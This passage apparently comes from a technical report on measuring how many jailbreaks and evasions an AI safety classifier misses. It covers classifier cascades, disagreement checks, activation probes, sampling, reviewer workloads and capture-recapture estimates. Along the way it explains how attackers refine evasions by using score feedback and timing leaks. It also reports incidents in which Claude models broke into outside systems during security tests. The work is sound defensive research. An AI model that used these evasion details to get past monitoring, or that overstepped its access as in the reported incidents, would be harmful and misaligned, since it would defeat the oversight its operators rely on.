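When an evasion fools the probe, the operator loses all of this, because the record contains one low score with nothing to compare it to. For the 40 misses in the example, the cascade gives the operator no more evidence than a single classifier would. The threshold makes this problem harder to notice. In the two-stage version, Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold to catch the vast majority of attacks from their own internal tests, but a new kind of attack might score quite differently.

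An operator can also send a random sample of the low-scoring exchanges to the second classifier without letting it act on them. A 0.1% sample would add 9,450 exchanges a day to the 550,000 the second stage already handles, increasing its work by less than 2%. At one miss in 236,000 exchanges, the sample would include a miss only about once every 25 days. It would become useful sooner if an evasion that fools the probe became common.

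### Disagreement between two classifiers

Evading one classifier often leaves another unaffected, so a large difference between their scores may indicate an evasion. Leong tested this with a small classifier fine-tuned from DeBERTa. He used an automated method to alter 100 harmful prompts so that this classifier would score them as safe, and 49 scored below its threshold of 0.5, including two that had been below it before he altered them. He then scored the same prompts with a second classifier, Meta's Llama Guard 3. He counted an evasion as detected if the two scores differed by more than they did on 95% of clean inputs.

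The second classifier exposed 37 of the 49, or 76%. When Leong added random text of the same length to the same prompts, the alarm went off for only 6 of 49, so it was not just a reaction to gibberish. A different second classifier exposed 46, and using both together exposed 48. But adding classifiers also adds false alarms, and Leong did not adjust the thresholds to compensate.

In a separate trial, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini screened 200 prompts, and a larger model, GPT-4.1, scored them for comparison. Disagreement between the two models exposed just one of the 50 harmful prompts, because almost none had fooled GPT-4o mini. Thirty were plain harmful requests, and the other 20 had been altered to deceive DeBERTa, but the alterations didn't deceive these models. The two models gave the harmful prompts average scores of 0.81 and 0.78, which left little disagreement to detect, and GPT-4o mini would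 have blocked most of them on its own.

The one in 50 therefore shows that disagreement measures whether an input has fooled only one of the two models, not whether it is harmful. It is not evidence of 49 successful evasions. The signal also disappears when an input fools both models, which is the case an operator most needs to know about. In another of Leong's experiments, someone with full access to two closely related classifiers attacked both at once, and 11 of 20 prompts ended up below both thresholds. Five of those 11 had already scored as safe on one classifier before the attack.

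Leong proposes responses for when there is no other sign that traffic has changed. He presents them as rules of thumb that still need validation.

| Live classifier | Second model | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | Flags | Block as usual |
| Does not flag | Scores 0.99 or more | Escalate as a suspected evasion |
| Does not flag | Scores from 0.5 to 0.99 | Send to a human reviewer |
| Does not flag | Scores below 0.5 | None, since there is no signal |
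| Either | Refuses to give a score | Treat as high risk and log separately |

Leong found no clear advantage in choosing a second classifier with a very different design from the first. The largest average gap in his tests was between two classifiers from the same family. He tested only four models, so he could not rule out an effect, and his results come from one type of automated attack on one main target. Someone who simply rewrites a request in misleading language may fool both classifiers for the same reason.

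Cost is a smaller obstacle. In the 200-prompt trial, using GPT-4.1 as the second model cost $0.223 per 1,000 prompts, so the invented service would pay about $2,230 a day to check everything. Full exchanges are longer than Leong's test prompts and would cost more to check. But the second model doesn't have to run on everything, and it can run after the user has the answer.

### Detectors that read the model's activations

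The probe in Cunningham and colleagues' cascade is one of a growing number of detectors that examine the language model's internal activations instead of its text. Published results for these detectors are often excellent. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained small classifiers on the activations of a Llama model and reported F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 99%, 83% and 84% on three collections of test prompts. For the 99% result, they used only the collection's plain prompts and left out its adversarial ones. If about half of the prompts they used were harmful, the reported precision and recall imply a false-alarm rate of about 0.3%. That rate is good on a test set, but it would produce 30,000 false alarms a day on the invented service.

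In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors of this kind on four open language models against 12 families of published jailbreaks. They set each threshold so that the detector would flag 1% or 5% of real users' harmless prompts. At 1%, the best combination of detector and model caught an average of 41.6% of the attacks in each family. One detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.962 on Meta's Llama 3 but caught only 17.4%. ROC-AUC averages performance over all thresholds, and most of those would flag far too much harmless traffic for a live service.

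Some attacks scored just below the threshold. On Llama 2, the same detector caught 11% of one family of attacks when the threshold was set to flag 5.4% of harmless prompts, and all of that family when it was set to flag 7.6%. An operator who stored the scores might notice such a cluster, but would see almost no sign of it in a log of blocks. In other cases, a lower threshold would hardly have helped because the detector scored the attacks below most harmless prompts.

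Adding examples of a missed attack to a detector's reference data can improve detection of that attack but weaken detection of others. When Tehabsim and colleagues did this for one attack family, detection of that family on Llama 3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other 11 families fell from about 79% to 73%. On Mistral, another open model, the same change reduced detection of the target family and lowered the average for the others from 47% to about 10%. The version field in the record should therefore cover the detector's reference data too.

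These results look far worse than those of Cunningham and colleagues, whose probe let only about 1.4% of stored attacks succeed at a threshold that flagged 0.1% of WildChat. But the two tests measured different things. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on a large set of examples about weapons of mass destruction, applied it to the whole answer, and counted an attack as successful only if the answer was harmful. Tehabsim and colleagues tested general detectors on prompts alone and counted every attack prompt that a detector failed to flag, whether or not it would have worked. Probes can evidently do well in a narrow field with enough training data, but an operator can't assume the same of a ready-made detector. Neither test covered attackers who shape the model's activations to evade the probe.

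Activations can also guide changes to the model. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) skipped the layers where jailbreaks were most visible and blocked 78% of attempts, on a model whose safety training others had removed. The model kept its normal behaviour on 94% of harmless prompts. On the invented service, the other 6% would be about 600,000 exchanges a day, too many for the method to be used as a blocking rule on all traffic.

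### Reviewer hours

More signals mean more alarms, and a team that can't keep up will start to ignore them. The table applies the rates above to the invented service, assuming a reviewer needs three minutes per exchange and reads for six hours a day.

| Exchanges to review | Number per day | Hours | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags from the live classifier | 5,000 | 250 | 42 |
| Disagreements, at 0.7% of traffic | 70,000 | 3,500 | 583 |
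| Alarms from a detector set to 1% | 100,000 | 5,000 | 833 |
| Escalated but not blocked | 545,000 | 27,250 | 4,542 |
| The 200 most suspicious unblocked exchanges | 200 | 10 | 2 |

In Leong's tests, GPT-4o mini, as the second model, raised a false alarm on 0.7% of 1,000 harmless prompts. His alarm for Llama Guard 3 was set to go off on about 5% of clean inputs, which would produce 500,000 alarms a day if live traffic behaved the same way.

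The objection rules out having people read everything the system records, but not the recording itself, because most records can sit unread until someone has a reason to search them. An operator can start from the reviewers' available hours and have the system fill them with the most suspicious exchanges, rather than set a review threshold and then discover the workload. A stronger classifier can shorten the list first. But if the ranking uses the same scores that an evasion has lowered, the evasion will rank low too, so reviewers should use some of their time to check exchanges that the system picks by other signals or at random.

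The operator also has to set thresholds using real traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues set one detector to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions. It flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of real users' prompts, depending on the language model. A company that hired ten reviewers based on the curated set would have needed 23 to 54 to handle real traffic.

### Keeping the signals from attackers

Every visible reaction helps someone who is refining an evasion. If the service displayed its score, a user could change a prompt gradually and keep the changes that lowered the score. Even a plain refusal reveals whether the score was above the threshold. Recording reveals nothing as long as the user sees the same response whether the system allowed the exchange, recorded a flag, or escalated and then cleared it.

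Response times can reveal an escalation as well. In Leong's trial, the first model took a median of 667 milliseconds, and the two models in sequence took 1,831. A user who noticed the extra second could infer that the first model had flagged the prompt. The operator can avoid this by sending the answer first and running the second model on the stored exchange later. If the second model has to approve the answer before it is sent, the operator could route some ordinary exchanges to that model at random, which would make a delay a less reliable sign of a flagged prompt.

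There is little evidence on how much a visible score helps attackers. Leong had a language model reword 30 harmful prompts up to 20 times each, showing it the DeBERTa classifier's score after each attempt. The model got one prompt below the threshold, with a score of 0.47. This test covered only one attacker and one classifier, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback. But hiding the score has little downside for an operator, so even a modest benefit to attackers is reason enough to hide it.

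Secrecy makes it harder for honest users to understand why the system refused them. Anthropic's list of categories for Fable 5 is a reasonable compromise. It describes what the company intends to block, with examples, but gives no scores for individual requests. An operator can likewise state publicly that it monitors stored exchanges without revealing which ones it has flagged.

### Why detecting evasion is nearly as hard as resisting it

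A more basic objection is that a detector for evasions may be as easy to fool as the classifier it supports. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a version of this for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier err. Most of the research concerns pictures, where the size of an alteration can be measured as the largest change to any pixel. A robust classifier correctly labels every altered version of a picture up to some size of alteration. A robust detector has an easier task because it may also reject an altered picture as suspicious instead of labelling it.

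Tramèr showed that anyone who has a detector robust up to a distance ε can build a classifier robust up to ε/2. The classifier first runs the detector on the altered picture. If the detector accepts the picture, the classifier uses the detector's label. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches all pictures within ε/2 for one that the detector accepts, and uses the label the detector gives that picture. The search always succeeds, because the original picture is within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. The label is also correct, because any picture the search finds is within ε/2 of the altered picture and therefore within ε of the original, and at that distance the detector accepts only pictures it labels correctly.

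The search would take far too long in practice, but the proof can be used to check claims about detectors. Suppose a detector for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, correctly handles 90% of pictures under alterations of up to 8/255 per pixel. Then a classifier with 90% accuracy at 4/255 must exist, but the best known classifier reached about 79%. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any researchers had built. Later tests broke many of these detectors completely. Tramèr doubts that the implied classifiers could be so much better just because they are slower. He argues that robustness seems to depend more on the amount of training data than on computation, and his construction needs no additional data.

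A pair of classifiers that raises an alarm when the two disagree is a detector in Tramèr's sense, because it either outputs an agreed label or rejects the input. His theorem is therefore a reason to doubt that such a pair could withstand every alteration, and Leong's attacker got past both classifiers in about half of the cases. The same doubt applies to a probe followed by a second classifier. Operators should be suspicious of any product that claims to detect nearly all evasions from the text of a single request.

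Monitoring can still be useful without meeting that standard. The theorem concerns a detector that must withstand the worst possible alteration of each input, whereas an operator may need to catch an evasion only once to begin an investigation. If 300 people use the same method and each use has an independent 1% chance of reaching a reviewer, the probability that at least one does is about 95%. Repeated uses of one method resemble each other, so the true probability could be much lower. The proof also covers only small alterations of a single input, while many jailbreaks rewrite a request completely. Unlike the detector in the theorem, an offline monitor can read the answer, the rest of the conversation and reports that arrive weeks later.

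## Estimating how much the classifier misses

On the hypothetical day, reviewers who read every flagged exchange can count the 400 harmful ones that the classifier caught, but not the ones it missed. To estimate recall, the operator also needs them to read exchanges that the classifier did not flag.

Companies often publish percentages that look like recall but leave out undetected cases. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. The 159 million excludes scam ads that neither Meta nor any user noticed, so the 92% would be the same however many such ads Meta missed. YouTube (2021) similarly said that automated systems detected 94% of the violating content on its site, which can only mean 94% of the violating content that YouTube found by any method.

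The reviewers have to sample unflagged exchanges at random. If they chose exchanges that looked suspicious, they would find more misses but could not tell how many remained in the rest. Random selection also avoids the selective labels problem, because the classifier's score then doesn't affect which unflagged exchanges are labeled.

### The rule of three

Suppose reviewers read 3,000 exchanges, drawn at random from the day's 9,995,000 unflagged ones, and find nothing harmful. A sample of this size could easily be clean even if the classifier had missed hundreds of harmful exchanges. The operator should therefore ask how many misses are compatible with the result, rather than rely on the simplest estimate, which is that the classifier missed nothing and had 100% recall.

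If a share p of the unflagged exchanges is harmful, the probability that a random sample of 3,000 includes no harmful exchange is (1 − p) to the power of 3,000. This probability falls as p rises, and it drops below 5% when p exceeds about 0.1%. If the sample contains no harmful exchanges, the upper bound on p at 95% confidence is therefore about 0.1%. For a clean sample of any reasonable size n, the rule of three puts this bound at about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

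A share of 0.1% would mean 9,995 missed exchanges. Recall could then be as low as 400 out of 10,395, or 4%. At three minutes per exchange and six hours of reading a day, one reviewer needs 25 working days to read the sample. From this, the operator learns only that recall is probably between 4% and 100%.

Such a sample cannot distinguish between the two hypothetical days that produced identical logs. It would contain no misses 97% of the time on the day with 100 misses, and still 62% of the time on the day with 1,600 misses and a recall of 20%.

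Larger samples give tighter bounds if they are clean, but they are less likely to be clean. The table shows this for the day with 100 misses.

| Sample size | Most misses, if the sample is clean | Lowest recall, if the sample is clean | Chance of a clean sample | Reviewer days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 9,995 | 4% | 97% | 25 |
| 30,000 | 1,000 | 29% | 74% | 250 |
| 100,000 | 300 | 57% | 37% | 833 |
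| 300,000 | 100 | 80% | 5% | 2,500 |

In a sample of 300,000 exchanges, reviewers would find three misses on average. Three misses imply about 100 in the day's traffic, which is correct, but a count this small varies so much by chance that the 90% interval runs from about 27 to 258. Recall would then be between 61% and 94%. That range is useful, but measuring one day of traffic this way takes 2,500 reviewer days.

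The operator can spread the work by reading 3,000 exchanges every day for a month. If all 90,000 contain no missed evasion, the classifier misses at most about 333 a day on average, and its average recall is at least 55%. This method works well when the error rate is steady, but poorly when a new kind of evasion appears. If one that adds 1,500 misses a day appeared two days before the end of the month, there would be about a 41% chance that the samples from those two days included no examples of it.

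### Drawing the sample properly

The bound applies only to the exchanges that could have entered the sample. If a tenth of the traffic comes from customers whose text the operator does not store, the operator learns nothing about that tenth from a clean sample of the rest. Users who have obtained a prohibited answer also have more reason than most to delete the conversation, so a sample drawn three weeks later will contain too few misses. The operator can prevent this by choosing exchanges at random as they occur and reviewing them promptly, as far as its privacy commitments allow.

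The estimate also depends on whether the sample consists of single exchanges or whole conversations. Whole conversations are easier to judge, because an exchange may make sense only alongside earlier ones. But misses tend to cluster, since a user who finds a working method will probably use it several times in a row. If reviewers read 300 conversations of ten exchanges each, they have read 3,000 exchanges but made only 300 independent draws. If they find no misses, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% of conversations, and the operator can't claim the 0.1% bound that 3,000 independently drawn exchanges would give. As a compromise, the operator can draw single exchanges and show reviewers the surrounding conversation, but have them label only the drawn exchange.

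### Sampling suspicious traffic more heavily

Most of the 9,995,000 unflagged exchanges are ordinary requests that no part of the system marked as suspicious. An operator with a cascade can separate these from exchanges that the first stage escalated and the second stage cleared, then sample each group at its own rate. This is called stratified sampling, and the groups are called strata.

Suppose the first stage escalates 10% of traffic, as in the earlier two-stage cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built. Of the 1,000,000 escalated exchanges, the second stage flags 5,000 and clears 995,000. Suppose also that 80 of the day's 100 misses are among the 995,000 cleared exchanges and 20 are among the 9,000,000 that never reach the second stage.

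The operator reviews all 995,000 cleared exchanges and finds all 80 misses. Reviewers then read a random 100,000 of the 9,000,000 and find no misses. By the rule of three, the larger group contains at most 270 misses (3/100,000 of 9,000,000). The day's total number of misses is therefore between 80 and 350, and recall is between 53% (400/750) and 83% (400/480). The true recall of 80% is inside this range.

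An unstratified sample of 100,000 would contain no misses only 37% of the time. When it did, it would give a slightly better lower limit on recall, 57%, but it would not rule out a recall of 100%. The sample from the 9,000,000 contains no misses 80% of the time, because most of the misses are outside that group and the operator has already counted them.

When the samples do contain misses, the operator has to weight them. If a group has N exchanges, and reviewers read n of them and find x misses, the estimated number of misses in that group is N × x / n. The estimated total, M, is the sum over the groups. Estimated recall is T / (T + M), where T is the number of correct flags. Each miss among the 995,000 counts once, because reviewers read that group in full. A miss in the sample from the 9,000,000 counts as 90, because reviewers read one exchange in 90.

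Finding a single miss can therefore change the estimate a great deal. If reviewers found one in the sample of 100,000, the estimated total would rise from 80 to 170 and estimated recall would fall from 83% to 70%. The lower limit on recall would fall from 53% to 44%. The estimate is correct when averaged over many repetitions, but on any one day it can only be 80, 170, 260 and so on, never the true value of 100. The usual formula for the standard error wrongly gives zero for a group in which reviewers found no misses, a mistake that the rule of three avoids.

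If the operator only wants an estimate, sampling both groups is more efficient than reviewing one in full. Under a rule that the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, the sampling rate in each group should be proportional to the standard deviation within it, which for rare events is close to the square root of their frequency. In the example, misses are about 36 times as common among the escalated exchanges, so reviewers should sample those at six times the rate. With 100,000 reviews in total, they would read about 40,000 escalated exchanges and 60,000 others. The estimate would be as precise as one from an unstratified sample of 200,000. The operator doesn't know the frequencies in advance, but a rough guess from earlier months is enough to get most of the benefit.

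A full review also gives the operator 80 actual cases to investigate. People could not do it alone, since reading 995,000 exchanges would take more than 8,000 reviewer days. A language model would have to screen the exchanges first and send reviewers the ones it classifies as harmful.

The same weighting works without fixed groups. The system can give each exchange its own probability of selection, which rises with the classifier's score, and store it in the exchange's record. Each miss that reviewers find then counts as one divided by its probability. If some probabilities are too small, a single miss can sharply raise the estimate. An evasion lowers the score, so an exchange that uses it may have only a one in 10,000 chance of selection, and finding one would add 10,000 to the estimated misses. Setting a minimum probability for every exchange limits these jumps, but reviewers then read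 more exchanges that contain no misses.

Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), reports that the company runs a second review on a random 5% of the traffic its first-stage probes did not flag. However, these probes are meant to detect misbehaviour by the models, not evasion by users.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

The examples so far assume that the grader labels every exchange in the sample correctly. Real graders, whether people or language models, miss some harmful exchanges and label some harmless ones as harmful.

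Epidemiologists have a standard correction for a test's errors, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. If s is the grader's recall, f is its false-alarm rate on harmless exchanges, and p is the true share of harmful exchanges in the sample, then the grader marks a share q = s × p + f × (1 − p) as harmful. Solving for p gives p = (q − f) / (s − f).

The correction works well when harmful cases are common. In a sample of 1,000 with 100 harmful exchanges, a grader with a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would mark about 90 harmful exchanges and one harmless one. Dividing those 91 by the grader's recall gives about 101, so the false alarm barely affects the estimate.

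On the invented service, the same grader would be almost useless by itself. A random sample of 100,000 unflagged exchanges would contain about one miss. The grader would have a 90% chance of marking it, but would also mark about 100 harmless exchanges. An operator who counted all 101 marked exchanges as misses would estimate that the classifier misses more than 10,000 exchanges a day and has a recall of 4%, when its true recall is 80%.

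The formula subtracts the expected 100 false alarms, but the actual number varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 10. The corrected estimate would be about 1,700 misses a day if the grader marked 115 exchanges, and about minus 1,700 if it marked 85. The one real miss makes no visible difference to either estimate.

The false-alarm rate is uncertain. If the operator measured it on 10,000 exchanges known to be harmless and the grader marked ten, the true rate could be between about 0.05% and 0.18%. The operator could then expect between 48 and 184 false alarms in the sample of 100,000, and could not use any formula to detect a single miss within that range. For false alarms to be rarer than misses, the grader would have to mark fewer than one harmless exchange in 100,000, and confirming this would take several hundred thousand labelled examples.

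It is better to have people check everything the grader marks. Reading 101 exchanges takes about five hours, compared with 5,000 hours for the full sample, and removes most of the false alarms. These reviewers must be very accurate, though. If they wrongly confirmed 2% of the false alarms, they would add two false misses to the one real miss, and the estimate would rise from about 100 misses to about 290. Since so few exchanges reach this stage, the operator can have two people judge each one separately and a specialist settle their disagreements.

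Checking the exchanges the grader marked doesn't find the harmful ones it overlooked. To account for those, the operator has to divide the estimate by the grader's recall, s. The same correction applies to the rule of three, so the bound for a clean sample of n exchanges becomes 3 / (s × n). The table shows how the range in the stratified example changes with the grader's recall, assuming the grader reads both groups and finds 80 confirmed misses in the first and none in the second.

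| Grader's recall | Misses in the escalated group | Most misses in the other group | Range for the classifier's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80 | 270 | 53% to 83% |
| 90% | 89 | 300 | 51% to 82% |
| 50% | 160 | 540 | 36% to 71% |

The grader's recall is the hardest of these numbers to measure. The operator needs to know it for harmful exchanges that the live classifier missed, which are probably harder to judge than the harmful examples in an ordinary test set. A grader that catches 95% of plain harmful requests may catch far fewer disguised ones, especially if its developers trained it on the same examples as the classifier. If an evasion method gets past both every time, the grader will find no examples of it, however large the sample.

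### How YouTube and Meta measure misses

Video sites and social networks have estimated their misses from random samples for years. YouTube publishes a violative view rate, the share of views that go to videos that break its rules. Google's *Transparency Report* explains that YouTube estimates this rate by sampling views and having reviewers decide which of the videos violate its guidelines. YouTube reports a 95% confidence interval but warns that the interval does not account for the quality of the reviewers' decisions. The rate excludes spam and any livestreams that did not later become ordinary videos.

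When YouTube first published its violative view rate in April 2021, the rate was between 0.16% and 0.18%. Firstpost's *YouTube discloses new 'Violative View Rate' metric* (2021) dates this figure to the last quarter of 2020. YouTube said the rate had fallen by more than 70% since the same quarter of 2017. The two quarters are not strictly comparable, because before 2019 YouTube calculated the rate from only the final 28 days of each quarter, but this difference is unlikely to explain so large a fall.

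Meta's equivalent, prevalence, estimates the share of content views that show violating material. Meta reports it separately for each type of violation and platform. In the last quarter of 2025, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook fell from 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16%. Meta attributes the drop to adjustments in its detection technology.

These companies can measure such rates because violations are far more common on their sites than misses are on the invented service. At a rate of 0.17%, a sample of 100,000 views contains about 170 violations, compared with one miss in 100,000 unflagged exchanges. If YouTube used a simple random sample, it would have to review roughly 650,000 views, including about 1,100 violations, to get an interval as narrow as 0.16% to 0.18%. For the same relative precision, the invented service would have to find 1,100 misses, which would mean reviewing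 111 million exchanges, or every unflagged exchange for eleven days.

Neither metric estimates recall. The violative view rate covers only what viewers saw, and it would fall if YouTube detected more violating videos or if people uploaded fewer. To calculate recall in views, YouTube would need to know how many views the removed videos would have attracted if they had stayed up. This is easier for an AI company, because each answer normally goes to one user and a blocked exchange counts as one exchange.

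Both rates also depend on what the company counts as a violation. Google's report says that the violative view rate will rise if the guidelines expand to cover new types of content. That happened in early 2025, when YouTube tightened its rules on online gambling and the rate rose slightly. When the metric was new, the NZ Herald pointed out that the data rested on YouTube's own rulings, so the rate might fall if YouTube judged fewer videos to be violations. No independent auditor checked the figures at the time.

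A change in how reviewers work can have the same effect. On Instagram, the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity appeared to rise in the last quarter of 2025, from between 0.06% and 0.07% to between 0.09% and 0.11%. Meta attributes the increase to better reviewer training and changes in the review process, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples. Different labels for only about 35 of every 100,000 sampled views were enough to raise the rate by about half. The new labels may well be more accurate, in which case the earlier figures were too low.

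Meta also plans to use AI tools to measure prevalence in its next reports, so the figures could shift again even if users see the same content. An operator that replaces its graders should have the old and new ones label the same sample for a while, to measure the difference between them before comparing results over time.

Meta also publishes a figure for wrongful removals, which it calls "enforcement precision". It reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all the content produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. This is easy to misread because it is a share of all content rather than of removals. The invented service would also be below 0.1%, although its precision in the usual sense is only 8%.

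### Estimating misses from two overlapping lists

An operator can use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many misses remain after two separate searches. Biologists use it to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, release them, and later make a second catch. If 80% of the second catch is marked, then the first catch probably contained about 80% of the fish in the lake.

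Suppose two offline monitors search the same day's unflagged traffic, and reviewers confirm what they find. Monitor A finds 80 missed exchanges, monitor B finds 20, and 16 are on both lists. Monitor A found 16 of B's 20, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all the exchanges the classifier missed, the total is 80 / 0.8 = 100. In general, the estimate is the product of the two list lengths divided by the number of exchanges on both lists, here 80 × 20 / 16.

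The two lists together contain 84 different exchanges, so an estimated 16 misses are on neither list. Chance gives this estimate a standard error of about 9, which puts the total number of misses between 84 and roughly 117, and the classifier's recall between 77% and 83%. This is far more precise than the estimates from the random samples, and the operator needs reviewers only for the cases that the monitors found.

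The precision depends on the assumption that the two monitors are independent, meaning that monitor B is as likely to find a miss that A found as one that A overlooked. This assumption can fail for fish if some are easier to catch than others, and it probably fails often for safety monitors. Almost any monitor can easily catch a harmful answer in plain English, but a disguised one may be hard for all of them to catch.

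If both monitors tend to find the same easy cases, the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low. In the extreme case, all 20 misses that B finds are also on A's list. The estimate is then 80 × 20 / 20 = 80, which implies that A found every miss, although 20 remain undetected. The operator would estimate recall at 83% instead of 80%. The error is this small only because so few misses were hard to find.

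The number of misses can exceed the estimate by any amount. Suppose the estimate is correct at 100 misses and a recall of 80%, and then a new evasion adds 300 misses that neither monitor can detect. The monitors' two lists do not change, so the estimate stays the same, but there are now 400 misses and the true recall is 50%.

An operator can at least calculate how much a given amount of dependence would change the estimate. In the original example, 64 misses are only on A's list, 4 are only on B's and 16 are on both. The number on neither list is k × 64 × 4 / 16, or 16k, where k is the odds that B finds a case that A found, divided by the odds that B finds one that A overlooked. If A and B are independent, k is 1 and 16 misses remain unfound. If k were 5, 80 would remain unfound, and the classifier's recall would be 71% instead of 80%. The two lists contain no information about k, so the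 operator has to choose a plausible range from other evidence. When the shorter list lies entirely within the longer one, the formula gives zero unfound misses for every value of k, so a complete overlap should make an operator more suspicious of the estimate.

Dependence between the monitors can also make the estimate too high. If A looks mainly for biological weapons and B mainly for hacking, they will share few cases even if each finds nearly everything in its own field. With only two cases in common, lists of 80 and 20 would give an estimate of 800 misses. The operator should estimate each field separately, using two monitors that both cover it.

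Errors on the lists also distort the estimate. If the four cases found only by B were false alarms, removing them would leave B with 16 cases, all of them on A's list. The estimate would then fall from 100 to 80, which would include no misses beyond those already found. The monitors must also cover the same traffic over the same period, and the operator has to match exchanges by their codes, since counting one exchange as two cases would inflate the total.

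Adding a third monitor lets the operator estimate how strongly pairs of monitors depend on each other. It doesn't reveal evasion that none of the three can detect, and three language models trained on similar data may well share blind spots.

The assumption is safest when one list is a random sample of all misses, because it then doesn't matter which kinds of misses the other monitor tends to catch. A random audit produces such a list, but at one miss per 100,000 exchanges it would be extremely short. Reports from outside the company are more promising as a second list because they don't depend on how a monitor classifies the text, though people are more likely to report some kinds of harm than others. With seeded tests, the operator doesn't have to estimate the total because it knows how many cases it planted, but the tests measure recall only on those cases.

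## Searching stored traffic for missed cases

A random sample lets an operator estimate how many harmful exchanges the classifier missed, but it contains very few of them. An operator who wants cases to investigate can find them much faster by searching where misses are most likely. However, the number found this way is a poor guide to the classifier's recall. If a search finds 54 misses one day and 108 the next, the increase may be due to a worse classifier or a better search.

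### From the archive to the reviewers

An offline monitor, usually a language model, does most of the searching. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains that offline monitors can outperform live classifiers because they face looser limits on time and computation. A live classifier has to keep pace with the answer as the user reads it, so developers keep it small. Anthropic's production classifiers were smaller than the earlier versions that outside testers had attacked. An offline monitor can spend a minute on one exchange, but it can't stop an answer that the user has already received.

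Anthropic wanted its offline monitors to find jailbreaks that people were using and to measure how often people discovered new ones. In its companion report on activating these protections, Anthropic says monitoring also shows how often the live classifiers block legitimate requests.

The search can cover only what the operator has kept. To judge an exchange, a monitor needs the request, the full answer, the earlier turns of the conversation, any attached files and the developer's hidden instructions to the model. If these records take up 8 kilobytes per exchange, the invented service would produce 80 gigabytes a day, or 2.4 terabytes in 30 days, which is cheap to store.

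The text should reach the archive by a route that doesn't depend on the classifier. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports a case in which a setting intended for internal use switched off both blocking and logging. As a result, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where about 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, gave feedback on its models. Anthropic could later search the 133 million exchanges only by using the raw transcripts.

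The operator then chooses which stored exchanges to rescore. Suppose the offline monitor catches 90% of the misses it rescores and falsely flags 0.1% of harmless exchanges. On the invented service, 60 of the day's 100 misses are among the 545,000 exchanges that the first stage of the cascade escalated and the second stage cleared. The table compares searching that group with searching all unflagged exchanges, again assuming that a reviewer reads 120 exchanges a day.

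| Traffic searched | Exchanges | Misses found | False alarms | Reviewer days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated and cleared | 545,000 | 54 | 545 | 5 |
| All unflagged | 9,995,000 | 90 | 9,995 | 84 |

The narrower search finds more than half as many misses with about 6% of the reading. Its advantage would probably be smaller in practice, because borderline exchanges cause more false alarms than recipes do. It would also never find the 40 misses that got past the first stage, so the operator should search some of the remaining traffic each day.

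The monitor should check the model's answer as well as the user's request. Many evasions disguise the request, but the user still needs a usable answer, which may be easier to recognise as harmful. Checking the answer also lets the monitor set aside requests that the model refused.

Reading the whole conversation helps because evasion usually takes persistence. In a public challenge that Anthropic ran on an early system, 339 participants got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four got past them on all eight. After the first seven, they still needed at least three hours of active effort for the last one. A reviewer who saw a single exchange from such a session might take it for a clumsy chemistry question, but the full conversation would show someone rewording it for hours.

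The operator then ranks the results, since the monitor will usually find more than reviewers can read. Multiplying the probability of harm by its severity gives a better order than probability alone, which would put a near-certain insult above a possible recipe for a nerve agent. Near-identical exchanges should share one place in the list, or a single popular evasion method could take up all the reviewers' time.

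Reviewers work faster if the monitor marks the passage that raised its score, but the mark also encourages them to agree with the monitor. The operator can check for this by including a few randomly chosen exchanges, each with a passage marked at random. If reviewers confirm harm in those too, they are relying too much on the mark.

### Two large searches at Anthropic

Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that a person had sent in the 133 million exchanges for harmful biological content. According to The Next Web, the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, about one for every 111,000 exchanges. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people attack a model to test it. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with possible dual uses but no clearly concerning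 misuse.

This shows how much a search can reduce the reading, but the clean result doesn't rule out missed cases. Sonnet 5 read only the human side of each conversation, so it could have overlooked a harmless-looking request that drew a harmful answer. The 30 red-teaming transcripts are also a small sample. Even if none of them was concerning, up to about 35 of the 378 they were drawn from could have been, at 95% confidence. Those transcripts matter because Anthropic concluded that a malicious person could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors, and such a person's harmful requests would have looked like ordinary work.

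Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It also says the discovery makes it more likely that other problems of this kind exist.

Anthropic (2026) describes a larger search in its assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside computer systems during security tests. The company was looking for misbehaviour by its models, but an operator could search for evasion by users in much the same way. Anthropic had first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three of the incidents. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that this search had left out, so a better monitor would not have found it.

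Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage selected 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) with simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those in the second. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. Finding the known cases is a useful but weak check, because the search's designers already knew what those cases looked like. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company also extended its offline monitoring to most of its internal use of AI agents.

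### Rescoring old traffic after an update

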